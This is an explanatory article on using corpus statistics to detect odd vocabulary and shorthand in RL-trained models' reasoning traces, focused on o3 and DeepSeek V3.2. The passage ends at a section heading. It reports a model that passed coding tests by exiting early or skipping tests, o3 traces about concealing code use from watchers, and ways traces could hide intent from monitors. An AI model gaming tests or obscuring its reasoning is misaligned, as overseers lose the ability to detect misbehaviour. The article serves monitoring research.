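# Detecting shorthand and odd vocabulary in the reasoning of AI models trained by reinforcement learning

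## Reasoning traces and how training can change their wording

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, usually starts out as ordinary English, but in some models it becomes less so during training. The model drops small words, keeps using a handful of unexpected words, and gives familiar words new senses. The best-known case is o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. In one test, o3 was told not to use code for its calculations, and its trace contained this: "They can inspect vantage of conversation—they will know because I'm executing code".

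Most of that is clear: somebody may look at the conversation, and running code would reveal what the model is hiding. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) published the excerpt in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, and read it in much the same way. The meaning of "vantage" is less clear. It might stand for "view" or "record", it might be left over from a longer phrase such as "from their vantage", or it might add nothing, since the sentence makes sense without it. Other parts of o3's traces are much harder to understand. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* begins with one that can't be paraphrased at all, "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

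### Tokens, traces and training

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word may take several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. A trace is a long run of tokens, sometimes many thousands. The software developer Armin Ronacher says the industry has made traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". Special marker tokens separate the trace from the answer, but both use the same vocabulary.

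Models do use the trace to compute, though. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can only get so far in the computation behind a single token, a limit researchers call its depth. *On Thinkish* compares this to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in one's head, where the first partial product, 17,468, is easy to find but hard to remember while working out the next. Writing it down removes that difficulty. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more exactly for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Computation in a transformer passes upwards through a stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through written tokens. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace, but Korbak and colleagues add that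 this does not guarantee that a person can understand what is written there.

Developers first obtained reasoning traces by asking for them in the prompt, then by supervised fine-tuning on example traces, and later by reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. At every position the procedure takes the token that actually comes next in the example and adjusts the model so that this token becomes a little more probable. Every word counts, down to "the" and "of". If the examples are in good English, the model gets a correction whenever it strays from good English. (If the examples are odd, the model learns the oddities, which matters when a developer trains a new model on the traces of an old one.)

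Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing a trace and an answer each time. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and the training step then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. The model has no example text to copy, and the program doesn't score the trace. The blogger 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that everything in a successful attempt becomes slightly more likely, including a stumble that happened to sit next to good reasoning.

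Some developers also subtract a length penalty from the reward, because generating tokens takes time and money. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is a thousandth of a point per token. A correct answer then scores 0.6 if it takes 400 tokens and 0.7 if it takes 300. A model can therefore earn more by dropping articles and connectives, even though nobody grades its style. Korbak and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that such a penalty could lead a model to cut short important steps of its reasoning.

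During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They can give the same prompts to an early and a late checkpoint to see what the training in between has changed. Before any safety training, o3 went through a long stage of reinforcement learning for capabilities. The "vantage" excerpt comes from a late checkpoint of that stage, so safety training cannot have caused its wording. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint if traces become hard to monitor late in a run.

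### Why the wording is free to move

The freedom follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for a trace, $y$ for the correct answer and $\pi$ for the probabilities that the model assigns. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express the model's chance of earning the reward as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

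To calculate the model's average score, we multiply the chance that it writes each possible trace by the chance that the right answer follows, then add up the results. Suppose a plainly worded trace and an oddly worded one each lead to the right answer nine times in ten. A model scores 0.9 on average whether it always writes the plain trace, always writes the odd one, or mixes the two. The reward favours neither, so accident or some slight side advantage can determine which one the model writes.

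Sullivan and Koller prove this formally. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can move a model arbitrarily far from human language without expected reward ever falling, while the fixed set of examples in supervised fine-tuning limits how far the model can move. They acknowledge that the theorem describes what training permits and doesn't predict how far a real model will move in practice.

Some aspects of training also favor ordinary wording. A model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it tends to produce ordinary sentences. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are probably also the most useful sentences for reaching a correct answer, in which case the reward reinforces them. Some training runs do produce readable traces. The robotics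 paper *R^3* (2026) compares traces for the same 30 scenes from a base model, from the model after an intermediate stage of training, and from the model after reinforcement learning. The base model kept to a clean format in 19 of the 30 scenes, and both later versions did so in all 30. The paper describes the traces as chaotic at first, then terse, then deliberate. Thirty scenes from one narrow task reveal little about o3, but they show that reinforcement learning doesn't always garble a trace.

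### Reading traces for misbehaviour

The wording matters most to people who use traces to catch a model cheating or deceiving its users. Usually a second model reads the traces for them. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI during the training of a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had found two ways to pass coding tests without solving the tasks. It either quit the program before all the tests had run or raised an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. The researchers set up two monitors, each using GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a simple prompt. One was given only the model's actions and outputs, and the other was also given its traces. Of the cases identified by a plain text search for the two tricks, the monitor without traces caught 60% and the monitor with traces caught 95%.

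Much of that advantage depends on phrases such as "Let's hack", which GPT-4o interprets as a person would. A weaker model can monitor a stronger one as long as both use words in the same way. If the stronger model uses a familiar word with a private meaning, the monitor will most likely assume the ordinary meaning and may not notice anything wrong.

Monitoring can fail for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control their traces, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for its Astra model, whose traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In such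 cases, the revealing part of the reasoning is missing from the trace. With odd wording, the trace may contain all the reasoning, but the reader may still be unable to follow it.

### Four changes to one sentence

Discussions of "weird" or "illegible" traces often treat at least four different things as one. We can illustrate them by changing an invented sentence, from a model repairing a program, in one way at a time.

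| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The test fails because the function returns an empty list, so I should check the input. |
| An odd word appears | The test fails because the function returns an empty vantage list, so I should check the input. |
| The grammar is clipped | Test fails, function returns empty list, check input. |
| A familiar word changes its meaning | The test sleeps because the function returns an empty list, so I should check the input. |
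| The text falls into a loop | The test fails because the function returns an empty list empty list empty list empty list empty list |

The stray "vantage" gives the reader no information, but if it keeps appearing, counting words will reveal it, because people seldom use the word when they write about programs. The clipped version has eight words to the original's sixteen and looks much like a programmer's private notes. Along with padding, it has lost "because" and "so", and the reader has to supply the links in the reasoning.

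Odd vocabulary is hard to detect when a model gives a common word a new meaning. If a model regularly wrote "sleeps" to mean "fails", its sentences could still be grammatical and contain only common words. A reader who knows programming would reasonably but wrongly picture a program that pauses, and would have to compare many uses of the word to discover the mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had this trouble with o3, and needed extensive manual review to spot terms such as "watchers" (roughly, whoever might be overseeing the model). They contrast these terms with "disclaim" and "illusions", which appear in visibly broken stretches of text.

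A few lines of code can find a loop, but loops distort other measurements. A loop that repeats "overshadow" fifty times adds fifty to that word's count, so a model with a few bad loops can appear to use the word everywhere.

These changes can occur together, as in "inspect vantage of conversation", which has an odd word and lacks a "the", but they may have separate causes. In the discussion around *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one participant who had worked on the o3 research reported that the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from the later safety training. The same participant said that shifts of meaning were already present after the capabilities stage. If that is right, a single score for "illegibility" would mix the effects of two kinds of training.

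There are therefore two separate questions: whether a reader or program can reliably detect each change and distinguish it from something innocent, such as a change of subject, and whether the odd wording means anything. "Vantage" could carry information, help the model in some way unrelated to the word's meaning, or be a habit that training happened to reinforce. Word counts can establish that o3 writes "overshadow" far more often than people do, but not what purpose, if any, the word serves.

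### Who can see a raw trace

Answering both questions requires raw traces, which most users of the leading models never see. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users get only summaries of the reasoning tokens, for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Claude 4 models. On Claude 5 and later, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default, and the documented setting for showing it returns a summary. Google also hid Gemini's raw reasoning. Developers who had relied on it for debugging called the removal a "massive regression", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

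Summaries of reasoning traces are close to useless for studying wording. A summary restates the main ideas, so it can hide a missing article or a stray "vantage". Customers can still tell how long the full trace was, at least at Anthropic, which charges them for all of its tokens.

Apart from any commercial reason, the companies have a good reason to hide raw traces from users. The traces may contain material that breaks a company's usage policies, so a company that displays them has a motive to train the model to make them presentable. Baker and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to conceal harmful intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers not to put strong training pressure on traces, and to have a separate model summarize or sanitize them for users. Korbak and colleagues saw a case for letting users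 read traces and report problems, but they feared the same pressure and made no recommendation.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and from what the laboratories choose to publish. Users can see the raw trace of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss but not those of its hosted models, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Published excerpts may not be typical. One participant in the debate around *The unintelligibility is ours* guessed that outsiders were seeing roughly the strangest one in a thousand of o3's traces. He withdrew the estimate when others pointed to the published word counts, but still thought the circulating examples were hand-picked. The researcher who had worked on o3 replied that the original paper nearly always included randomly chosen examples alongside the hand-picked ones.

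The same debate did not settle why other companies' traces look plainer than o3's. Their training may never have produced odd wording, or they may have trained it out. The companies disclose too little about how they train on traces for outsiders to tell which.

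## Over-represented words: comparing traces with a reference corpus

Anyone who has raw traces can look for odd vocabulary by counting words. Linguists and political scientists have long used the same method to find the words that distinguish one body of text from another, such as one party's speeches from another's. They have worked out most of the mathematics and encountered most of the pitfalls.

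### From traces to a ranked list

The analyst starts by splitting the traces into words. Words work better than the model's own tokens, because "overshadow" could be split into tokens that also occur in other words. The results also depend on small decisions, such as whether "overshadow" and "overshadows" count as one word or two. Converting everything to lower case merges Redwood, an AI safety organisation, with the tree. It also helps to remove program code and any text the model copied from its prompt, or the prompt's vocabulary will look like the model's own.

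The reference corpus gets the same treatment. The analyst then counts each word in both texts and compares the rates. Write $a$ for a word's count in the traces and $c$ for the total number of words there, and $b$ and $d$ for the same two numbers in the reference corpus. The frequency ratio is

$$r = \frac{a/c}{b/d}$$

In an invented example, "vantage" occurs 400 times in 1 million words of traces and 200 times in 100 million words of reference text. That is 400 uses per million words against 2, so the ratio is 200.

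The formula doesn't work when $b$ is zero. The usual fix, called smoothing, is to add a small number such as 0.5 to every count. The analyst then ranks the words by score and reads a sample of sentences containing the highest-scoring words.

Reading the passages where an over-represented word appears can change the judgment of whether it is an error. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion, and one list of the most Democratic words began with "bankruptci" (the software cut words down to stems). The word belonged to the debate because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to a bankruptcy bill to stop protesters at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy. Without that context the word looks like an error, and the count alone could not have provided it.

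### How much evidence stands behind a ratio

Suppose the traces also contain the typo "recalcualte" twice, and the reference corpus doesn't contain it at all. After adding 0.5 to each count, its ratio is 500, so it outranks a word that occurred 400 times. Monroe and colleagues had the same problem with Senate speeches. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, which makes sense, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Subtracting one rate from the other, instead of dividing, favored common words, because their rates have the most room to vary. The most Democratic word was then "to" and the most Republican was "the".

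Standard significance tests don't help much with rare words, because many of them assume that counts follow a normal distribution. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that if we expect a word 0.01 times in a passage of 100 words, this assumption overstates the significance of seeing it even once by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{20}$. Rare words, those with a frequency below one in 50,000, make up 20 to 30% of ordinary newswire text.

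Dunning's alternative compares two explanations of the counts. In one, the traces and the reference corpus share a single underlying rate for the word, $p = (a+b)/(c+d)$. In the other, each has its own rate, $p_1 = a/c$ and $p_2 = b/d$. The log-likelihood statistic measures how much better the second explanation fits:

$$G^2 = 2\ln\frac{L(p_1; a, c)\,L(p_2; b, d)}{L(p; a, c)\,L(p; b, d)}, \qquad L(p; k, n) = p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

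UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, from a language research centre at Lancaster University, uses a shorter version that is easier to work out by hand:

$$G^2 \approx 2\left(a\ln\frac{a}{E_1} + b\ln\frac{b}{E_2}\right)$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the counts we would expect if the word were equally common in both texts. "Vantage" appears 600 times in the combined 101 million words, so we would expect about 5.94 uses in the traces and 594.06 in the reference corpus. With the actual counts of 400 and 200, $G^2$ is about 2,932. Dunning's longer formula gives a value within 0.2 of this. Neither version needs smoothing, because a count of zero adds zero to the sum.

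By UCREL's thresholds, a $G^2$ above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. That threshold is too low for searching a whole vocabulary, because testing 25,000 words would yield about 250 false alarms even if the two texts came from the same writer. $G^2$ also grows with corpus size, so a large value does not necessarily mean a large difference. If we doubled the size of both corpora and all the counts, $G^2$ would double while the ratio stayed at 200.

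Monroe and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They kept a measure of the size of the difference, the logarithm of the odds ratio, and divided it by its own uncertainty. They also added a Dirichlet prior, which works roughly like mixing some imaginary text into both corpora before counting. If the imaginary text has $\alpha_0$ words in total and $\alpha$ of them are the word in question, then

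$$\delta = \ln\frac{a+\alpha}{c+\alpha_0-a-\alpha} - \ln\frac{b+\alpha}{d+\alpha_0-b-\alpha}, \qquad z \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+\alpha}+\frac{1}{b+\alpha}}}$$

The imaginary text moves every word's score towards "no difference". This barely changes the score of a word with hundreds of real uses, but it keeps the score of a word with two real uses close to "no difference". The table shows all three measures for the invented example, using 100,000 words of imaginary text in which each word has its average frequency across the two corpora. It also includes "the", assuming it makes up 6% of the reference corpus and 3% of the traces.

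| | "vantage" | "recalcualte" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in 1 million trace words | 400 | 2 | 30,000 |
| Uses in 100 million reference words | 200 | 0 | 6,000,000 |
| Frequency ratio, with 0.5 added to each count | 200 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood (short form) | 2,932 | 18.5 | 18,262 |
| z-score with Dirichlet prior | 60 | 0.5 | −120 |

The prior deals with the typo most firmly, with a z-score of 0.5 that nobody would take seriously. Log-likelihood puts it far below "vantage" but still counts it as significant. The strongest evidence of all concerns "the", which has grown rarer, so an analyst who wants over-represented words has to check the direction of each difference as well as its strength. (A fall in "the" is a sign of shorthand, which needs its own measures.)

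Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting function words before counting, although many programs do this to keep words like "the" out of the results. Deletion would remove "her" from an abortion debate, for example. It would also remove the evidence that a trace's grammar is changing. A better procedure is to use $G^2$ or $z$ to discard words with too little evidence, then rank the rest by ratio. Similarly, UCREL notes that corpus linguists increasingly report the size of a difference along with its significance.

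### Why a single score for the whole vocabulary hides jargon

It is tempting to skip the word list and calculate one number for how far the traces have moved from ordinary text. The best-known candidate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of word $i$ in the traces and $q_i$ its share in the reference corpus, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is in bits. If any word occurs in the traces and never in the reference corpus, its $q_i$ is zero and the whole sum is infinite, so "recalcualte" alone would be enough to ruin the measurement. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016), a study of two rival hashtags on Twitter, faced this problem and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It compares each text with an even mixture of the two, in which word $i$ has the share $m_i = \frac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i)$:

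$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}\right)$$

This is 0 if the two texts use every word equally often and 1 if they have no word in common. The sum has one term per word, so we can see how much each word adds. "Vantage" adds 0.00019 bits. "The" adds 0.0037 bits, about nineteen times as much, although its frequency only halved while that of "vantage" rose 200-fold.

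*Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015), which tracks changes in the vocabulary of English fiction, explains why. A word's contribution is its average frequency in the two texts multiplied by a factor for how unequal the two frequencies are. The factor is largest when the word is missing from one text, and the contribution then equals the average frequency. "Vantage" is already close to that maximum, since its contribution would rise only from 0.00019 to 0.0002 if the reference corpus didn't contain the word.

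Overusing ten words, each as much as "vantage", adds about 0.0019 bits to a model's total divergence, while leaving out half of its "the"s adds 0.0037. A model that only drops "the"s therefore gets the higher total, though many readers would find it much easier to follow than one that writes complete sentences with the ten overused words. A rise in the total during training is also ambiguous, because it could come from new jargon, clipped grammar or a larger share of chemistry questions.

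*Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) partly solves this by charting how much each word contributes to several such measures, including both divergences above. But "the" would still rank well above "vantage" in such a chart, so a search for jargon has to score each word separately, with a measure that doesn't favor common words.

### The words OpenAI found in o3

The o3 study used the simplest of these methods. The study first appeared in 2025 research on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tested whether models would covertly pursue goals their developers had not intended. OpenAI describes the method in a footnote to its post on metagaming. The researchers compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text, using a 2017 word count, and looked for extreme outliers. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer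 ensure genuine AI alignment* lists "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" among the words that stood out. "Overshadow" had the highest reported ratio, about 60,000.

How often "overshadow" appears in o3's traces depends on both this ratio and how rare the word is on the web. If the word appeared once per million words on the web, a ratio of 60,000 would make it 6% of the words in o3's traces, about as common as "the" in ordinary prose. If it appeared once per ten million words, it would make up 0.6% of them. The second is more plausible, but the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which is right. A plain rate is more informative here, and the metagaming post gives one for "Redwood", which o3 used more often than "OpenAI" across five tests. The rate reached about 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens, or 350 per million.

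Schoen has said in public comments that the odd words were more common in o3's traces on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, than in its traces on the scheming tests. A model has no need for "overshadow" in a physics problem, so the scheming tests' focus on deception and oversight can't be the main explanation for words like "illusions" and "disclaim".

Repetitive loops in the finished o3's traces may have inflated the ratio of 60,000. But even if nine out of ten uses came from loops, excluding those would still leave a ratio of about 6,000.

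### Rare words, subject terms and loops

When a word is rare or absent in the reference corpus, its frequency ratio can depend mainly on the constant the analyst adds to each count. Suppose a word occurs 20 times in our million words of traces and never in the 100 million reference words. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 4,100, adding 1 gives 2,100, and adding 0.01 gives about 200,000. $G^2$ needs no constant and is about 185 for this word.

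Published word counts add to the difficulty because they usually leave out the rarest words. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from about a trillion words of web text, excluding words that appeared fewer than 200 times. A word that appeared exactly 200 times would have a ratio of about 5,000 if it appeared just once in a million words of traces. Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* derives a shorter list from the same counts, keeping only the most common words, a third of a million out of more than 13 million. A word missing from such a list may have occurred thousands of times in the web text, so treating its count as zero exaggerates its ratio.

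An older reference corpus also lacks newer words. "ChatGPT" can't appear in a word count from 2017, because OpenAI released the product in 2022, but one of the o3 traces in the metagaming post contains the phrase "Myself as ChatGPT". A ranking by ratio could therefore place the model's own name among its most over-represented words. Printing the reference count beside each ratio makes such cases easy to spot. An analyst can also set a minimum reference count and list the words below it separately instead of discarding them, because some may be coinages.

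Subject terms cause a different kind of false alarm. "Benzene" will look heavily over-represented in traces about organic chemistry, and no statistic will remove it, even with an adequate reference count, because the difference is real. Monroe and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing speeches on a single topic. With traces, the analyst can run the comparison separately on several unrelated sets of questions and keep only the words that stand out in all of them. This excludes "benzene" but, on the evidence from GPQA and the scheming tests, keeps "overshadow". "Redwood" is hard to classify, because a test of AI safety might well lead a model to mention an AI safety organisation.

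Counting the traces that contain a word, rather than its total uses, helps distinguish a loop in one trace from a widespread habit. Suppose the million trace words come from 500 traces of 2,000 words each. If the model scatters its 400 uses of "vantage" at random, about 275 traces will contain the word. If the model gets stuck in a loop and repeats it 400 times in one trace, only that trace will. The ratio is 200 and $G^2$ is 2,932 in both cases, but the share of traces containing the word is 55% in the first and 0.2% in the second.

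$G^2$ doesn't detect the difference because it treats every word as an independent draw. Dunning acknowledges that neighbouring words influence one another, but argues that the influence fades quickly with distance. That is reasonable for news reports, but in a loop the influence doesn't fade, so 400 repetitions are closer to one observation than to 400.

The share of traces that contain a word can also mislead. WordFrequency.info, a site that sells word-frequency data, distinguishes a word's range, which is the number of texts that contain it, from its dispersion, which measures how evenly it is spread among them. A word might occur once or twice in each of 987 texts and many times in another 13, and its range of 1,000 would not show this imbalance. The share also depends on trace length. At 400 uses per million words, a trace of 2,000 words has a 55% chance of containing "vantage" and a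 trace of 500 words has an 18% chance. If training makes traces longer, the share will rise even if the model uses the word at the same rate. Cutting all traces to the same length before counting avoids this.

### What to compare the traces with

What counts as odd depends on the reference corpus, and four kinds are worth considering. General web text is the obvious choice because it is free and enormous, and different laboratories can use the same version, but it isn't a neutral sample of English. According to O'Reilly's edition of Norvig's chapter, "the" makes up only 2.2% of Google's trillion words, presumably because web pages contain many menus, lists and fragments. Our imaginary model, with "the" at 3%, seemed to be dropping articles when the reference figure was 6%, but the same traces would seem to have too many articles when compared with Google's corpus.

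Comparing traces with human worked solutions to the same problems would remove most of the subject terms, since "benzene" is as common in a chemist's solution as in a model's trace. But people tidy up their solutions before publishing them, so they contain few false starts, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" will look suspicious in any trace that reads like thinking aloud. Collections of solutions are also small. If "vantage" is as rare in chemists' solutions as in our reference corpus, a million words of their solutions would contain about two examples, and one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

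The model's own final answers could serve as a third reference corpus. They address the same questions and come from the same model, so the comparison cancels out habits common to all its writing and leaves only what is peculiar to the traces. This would include ordinary thinking aloud, since answers are as tidy as published solutions. The comparison would miss an odd word that had spread from the traces into the answers, which a developer would particularly want to know about.

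The closest-matching reference corpus is a set of traces from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, given the same prompts. Both sets contain reasoning about the same subjects, so a word the model has started to overuse stands out even if it is common elsewhere. "Scoreboard" is an ordinary word on the web, but OpenAI's checkpoint comparison shows that o3 seldom used it early in its capabilities training and used it more as training went on. This method misses words the model already overused at the earlier checkpoint, and outsiders can use it only if the developer releases the checkpoints.

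The table gives the results we would expect for four words.

| Word in the traces | Web text | Worked solutions | Model's own answers | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "benzene", from a chemistry question | Stands out | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| "wait", from thinking aloud | Stands out | Stands out | Stands out | Only if the model now backtracks more |
| "crucial", a habit in all the model's writing | Stands out | Stands out | Doesn't | Doesn't, if the habit is old |
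| "vantage", acquired late in training | Stands out | Stands out | Stands out, unless it has spread to the answers | Stands out |

OpenAI has published comparisons of the first and last kinds for o3. The other two are supported only by arguments like these, not by results. Comparing traces with the model's own answers would be easy, though, because anyone with access to raw traces normally has the answers too.

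Recent human text may be a worse reference than older text, because language models may have helped to write it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found an excess of words associated with language models in 89% of the papers from the end of 2025. If the rest of the web has changed even half as much, recent text will make words that models overuse look normal. This would affect words that models use in public, such as "crucial", more than words from hidden traces. It is still a good reason to prefer a word count from 2017, although that count lacks newer words such as "ChatGPT".

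### A well-designed count of scientific vocabulary

Earlier work from the same group shows how to handle most of these problems. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to find out how many scientists were using language models to write. For each word, they counted how many abstracts used it, so an abstract that contained "delve" ten times counted once.

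Some words were already becoming more popular, so they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and compared this expected frequency, $q$, with the real one, $p$. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. They calculated both the ratio $p/q$, which is useful for finding rare words, and the gap $p - q$, which is useful for finding common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" had a modest ratio, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

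The most valuable part of the design is the control, in which Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on every year from 2013 to 2023 to see how much vocabulary changes without language models. "Ebola" rose to 9.9 times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" to 40.4 times in 2017, a higher ratio than that of "delves". In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words crossed the researchers' threshold for excess use, compared with 454 in 2024.

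To separate subject terms from habits of style, annotators labelled all 900 excess words by hand as content words, such as "masks", or style words, such as "intricate", and set aside the ambiguous ones. The 2024 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, adds that the annotators couldn't see the year in which each word was flagged, so they couldn't favour the result they expected. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, and the 2024 words were nearly all style words. The labels distinguish a rise in "zika", which reflects subject matter, from a rise in "delves", which reflects style.

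In the preprint, the researchers also wrote more than 100 search patterns to remove copyright notices and similar text, which would otherwise have counted as new vocabulary whenever a journal changed its template. They added 1 to both the number of abstracts containing a word and the total number of abstracts, to avoid dividing by zero, and considered only words found in more than one abstract in 10,000. They left "mitogenome" out of their yearly examples because most of its uses came from a single journal, much as a single looping trace can account for most uses of a word.

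A developer could use nearly all of this method, with traces in place of abstracts and checkpoints in place of years. As a control, they could compare two neighbouring checkpoints from early in training to see how many words become more or less frequent for no interesting reason. Annotators could then label the words that stood out, without being told which checkpoint each word came from.

Kobak and colleagues couldn't distinguish abstracts that a language model had edited from those by scientists who had picked up words it often used and now used them unaided. A count of words in traces would also be ambiguous in a similar way. "Scoreboard" might become more frequent because the model has started to use it in place of another word, or because its reasoning is now more often about how somebody will score its work.

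## Shorthand: dropped words, abbreviations and switches of language

A model that starts leaving out "the" is probably leaving out other things too, and counting only "the" misses most of them. Four simple measures capture more of the ways grammar becomes clipped, and they need only the text of the trace.

| Measure | Calculation | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of function words | Function words ÷ all words | Equations, code and lists, which contain few of them |
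| Density of "to be" | Forms such as "is", "are" and "been" ÷ all words | "x = 5" in place of "x is 5"; contractions such as "it's" |
| Missing spaces | Punctuation marks with no space after them ÷ all punctuation marks | Decimals, code and web addresses |
| Sentence length | Words ÷ sentences | Missing full stops, which make two sentences look like one |

A model repairing a program might shorten "The linter is complaining" to "linter complaining" (a linter checks code for likely mistakes). Function words ("the" and "is") make up 50% of the full sentence, and forms of "to be" (just "is") make up 25%. Both figures are zero for the clipped version. Missing spaces are just as easy to count. The share of commas with no space after them is 0% in "1, 2, 3, 4" and 100% in "1,2,3,4".

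Relying on one measure is risky. "The test fails because the function returns an empty list, so I should check the input" can shrink to "Test fails, function returns empty list, check input". Function words make up half of the first version's sixteen words and none of the second's. But neither version contains a form of "to be", so counting those forms would not detect the change. Fixing a false positive can also make a measure miss real cases. If we ignore punctuation between digits, "3.14" is no longer flagged for a missing space, but neither is "1,2,3,4", where spaces are missing.

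Connectives such as "because" matter most among function words. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes the effect of losing them when people shorten text before giving it to a model. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting tokens, may delete "therefore", and the next model then has to infer the connection. Telegraph English, a notation that rewrites the text, keeps the connection as the symbol ∴. For traces, it makes sense to count connectives separately from articles and to include symbols such as ∴ and → among them, because otherwise a change of notation will look like a loss of logical connections.

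All four measures are noisy in short passages. If 4% of a model's words are forms of "to be", a passage of 100 words contains four on average, but two or six would not be unusual. We need thousands of words from each model, or from each part of a trace, before we can be fairly confident that a fall from 4% to 3% isn't due to chance.

### Terse, compressed and private

People who call a trace "compressed" may mean that it is terse, with fewer words; that it is compressed in the strict sense, with more information in each token; or that it is private, so that readers other than the model can't follow it.

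These properties often go together, but they don't have to. A telegram is terse, but anyone can read it. A line of algebra packs a lot into a few symbols and is clear to anyone who has learned algebra. A child's secret code that adds a nonsense syllable to every word is private but longer than the original. In the LessWrong debate about o3, the participant who had worked on the model compared its traces after capabilities training to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that had evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read. A trace like that is private, but its tokens may or may not carry much information.

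Each property needs its own test. We can tell whether a trace is terse by counting its words. To show that it is compressed, we have to compare the number of tokens in two wordings of the same content. To find out whether it is private, we need someone else to try to read it.

### Abbreviations that save nothing

In 2026, 1a3orn looked for signs of compression in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The model was solving logic puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model had almost certainly never seen these ones before.

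Near the start of a trace, the model wrote mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Later it dropped more verbs, left out spaces and wrote in fragments. 1a3orn checked this impression with two of the measures above. As the traces went on, the density of "to be" fell at every level of sampling randomness tested, and the share of punctuation marks not followed by a space rose.

DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand often saved no tokens, which counts against the obvious explanation that the model invented it because DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty. In one trace, the model set up short names for the animals. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each, and so are "Ct" and "Bd". When 1a3orn wrote out the abbreviations in a later 92-token passage, its length fell to 89 tokens.

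The abbreviations do make sense for a person writing by hand or typing in a hurry, since "Dg" is a letter shorter than "Dog". 1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating human shorthand from its training data rather than inventing a more efficient language.

A length penalty could explain the dropped words, even if it can't explain "Dg". Common words such as "the" and "is" usually take one token each, so "linter complaining" is probably two tokens shorter than the full sentence. The penalty is a weaker explanation for why the clipping increases over a trace, because a token counts the same at the end as at the beginning. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so early clipping may lead to more. Or the later stages of a puzzle may involve more checking of cases, which people also write tersely. 1a3orn tracked changes within traces on one kind of puzzle, not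 changes over training, so we don't know when V3.2 acquired the habit.

### Measuring information with token frequencies

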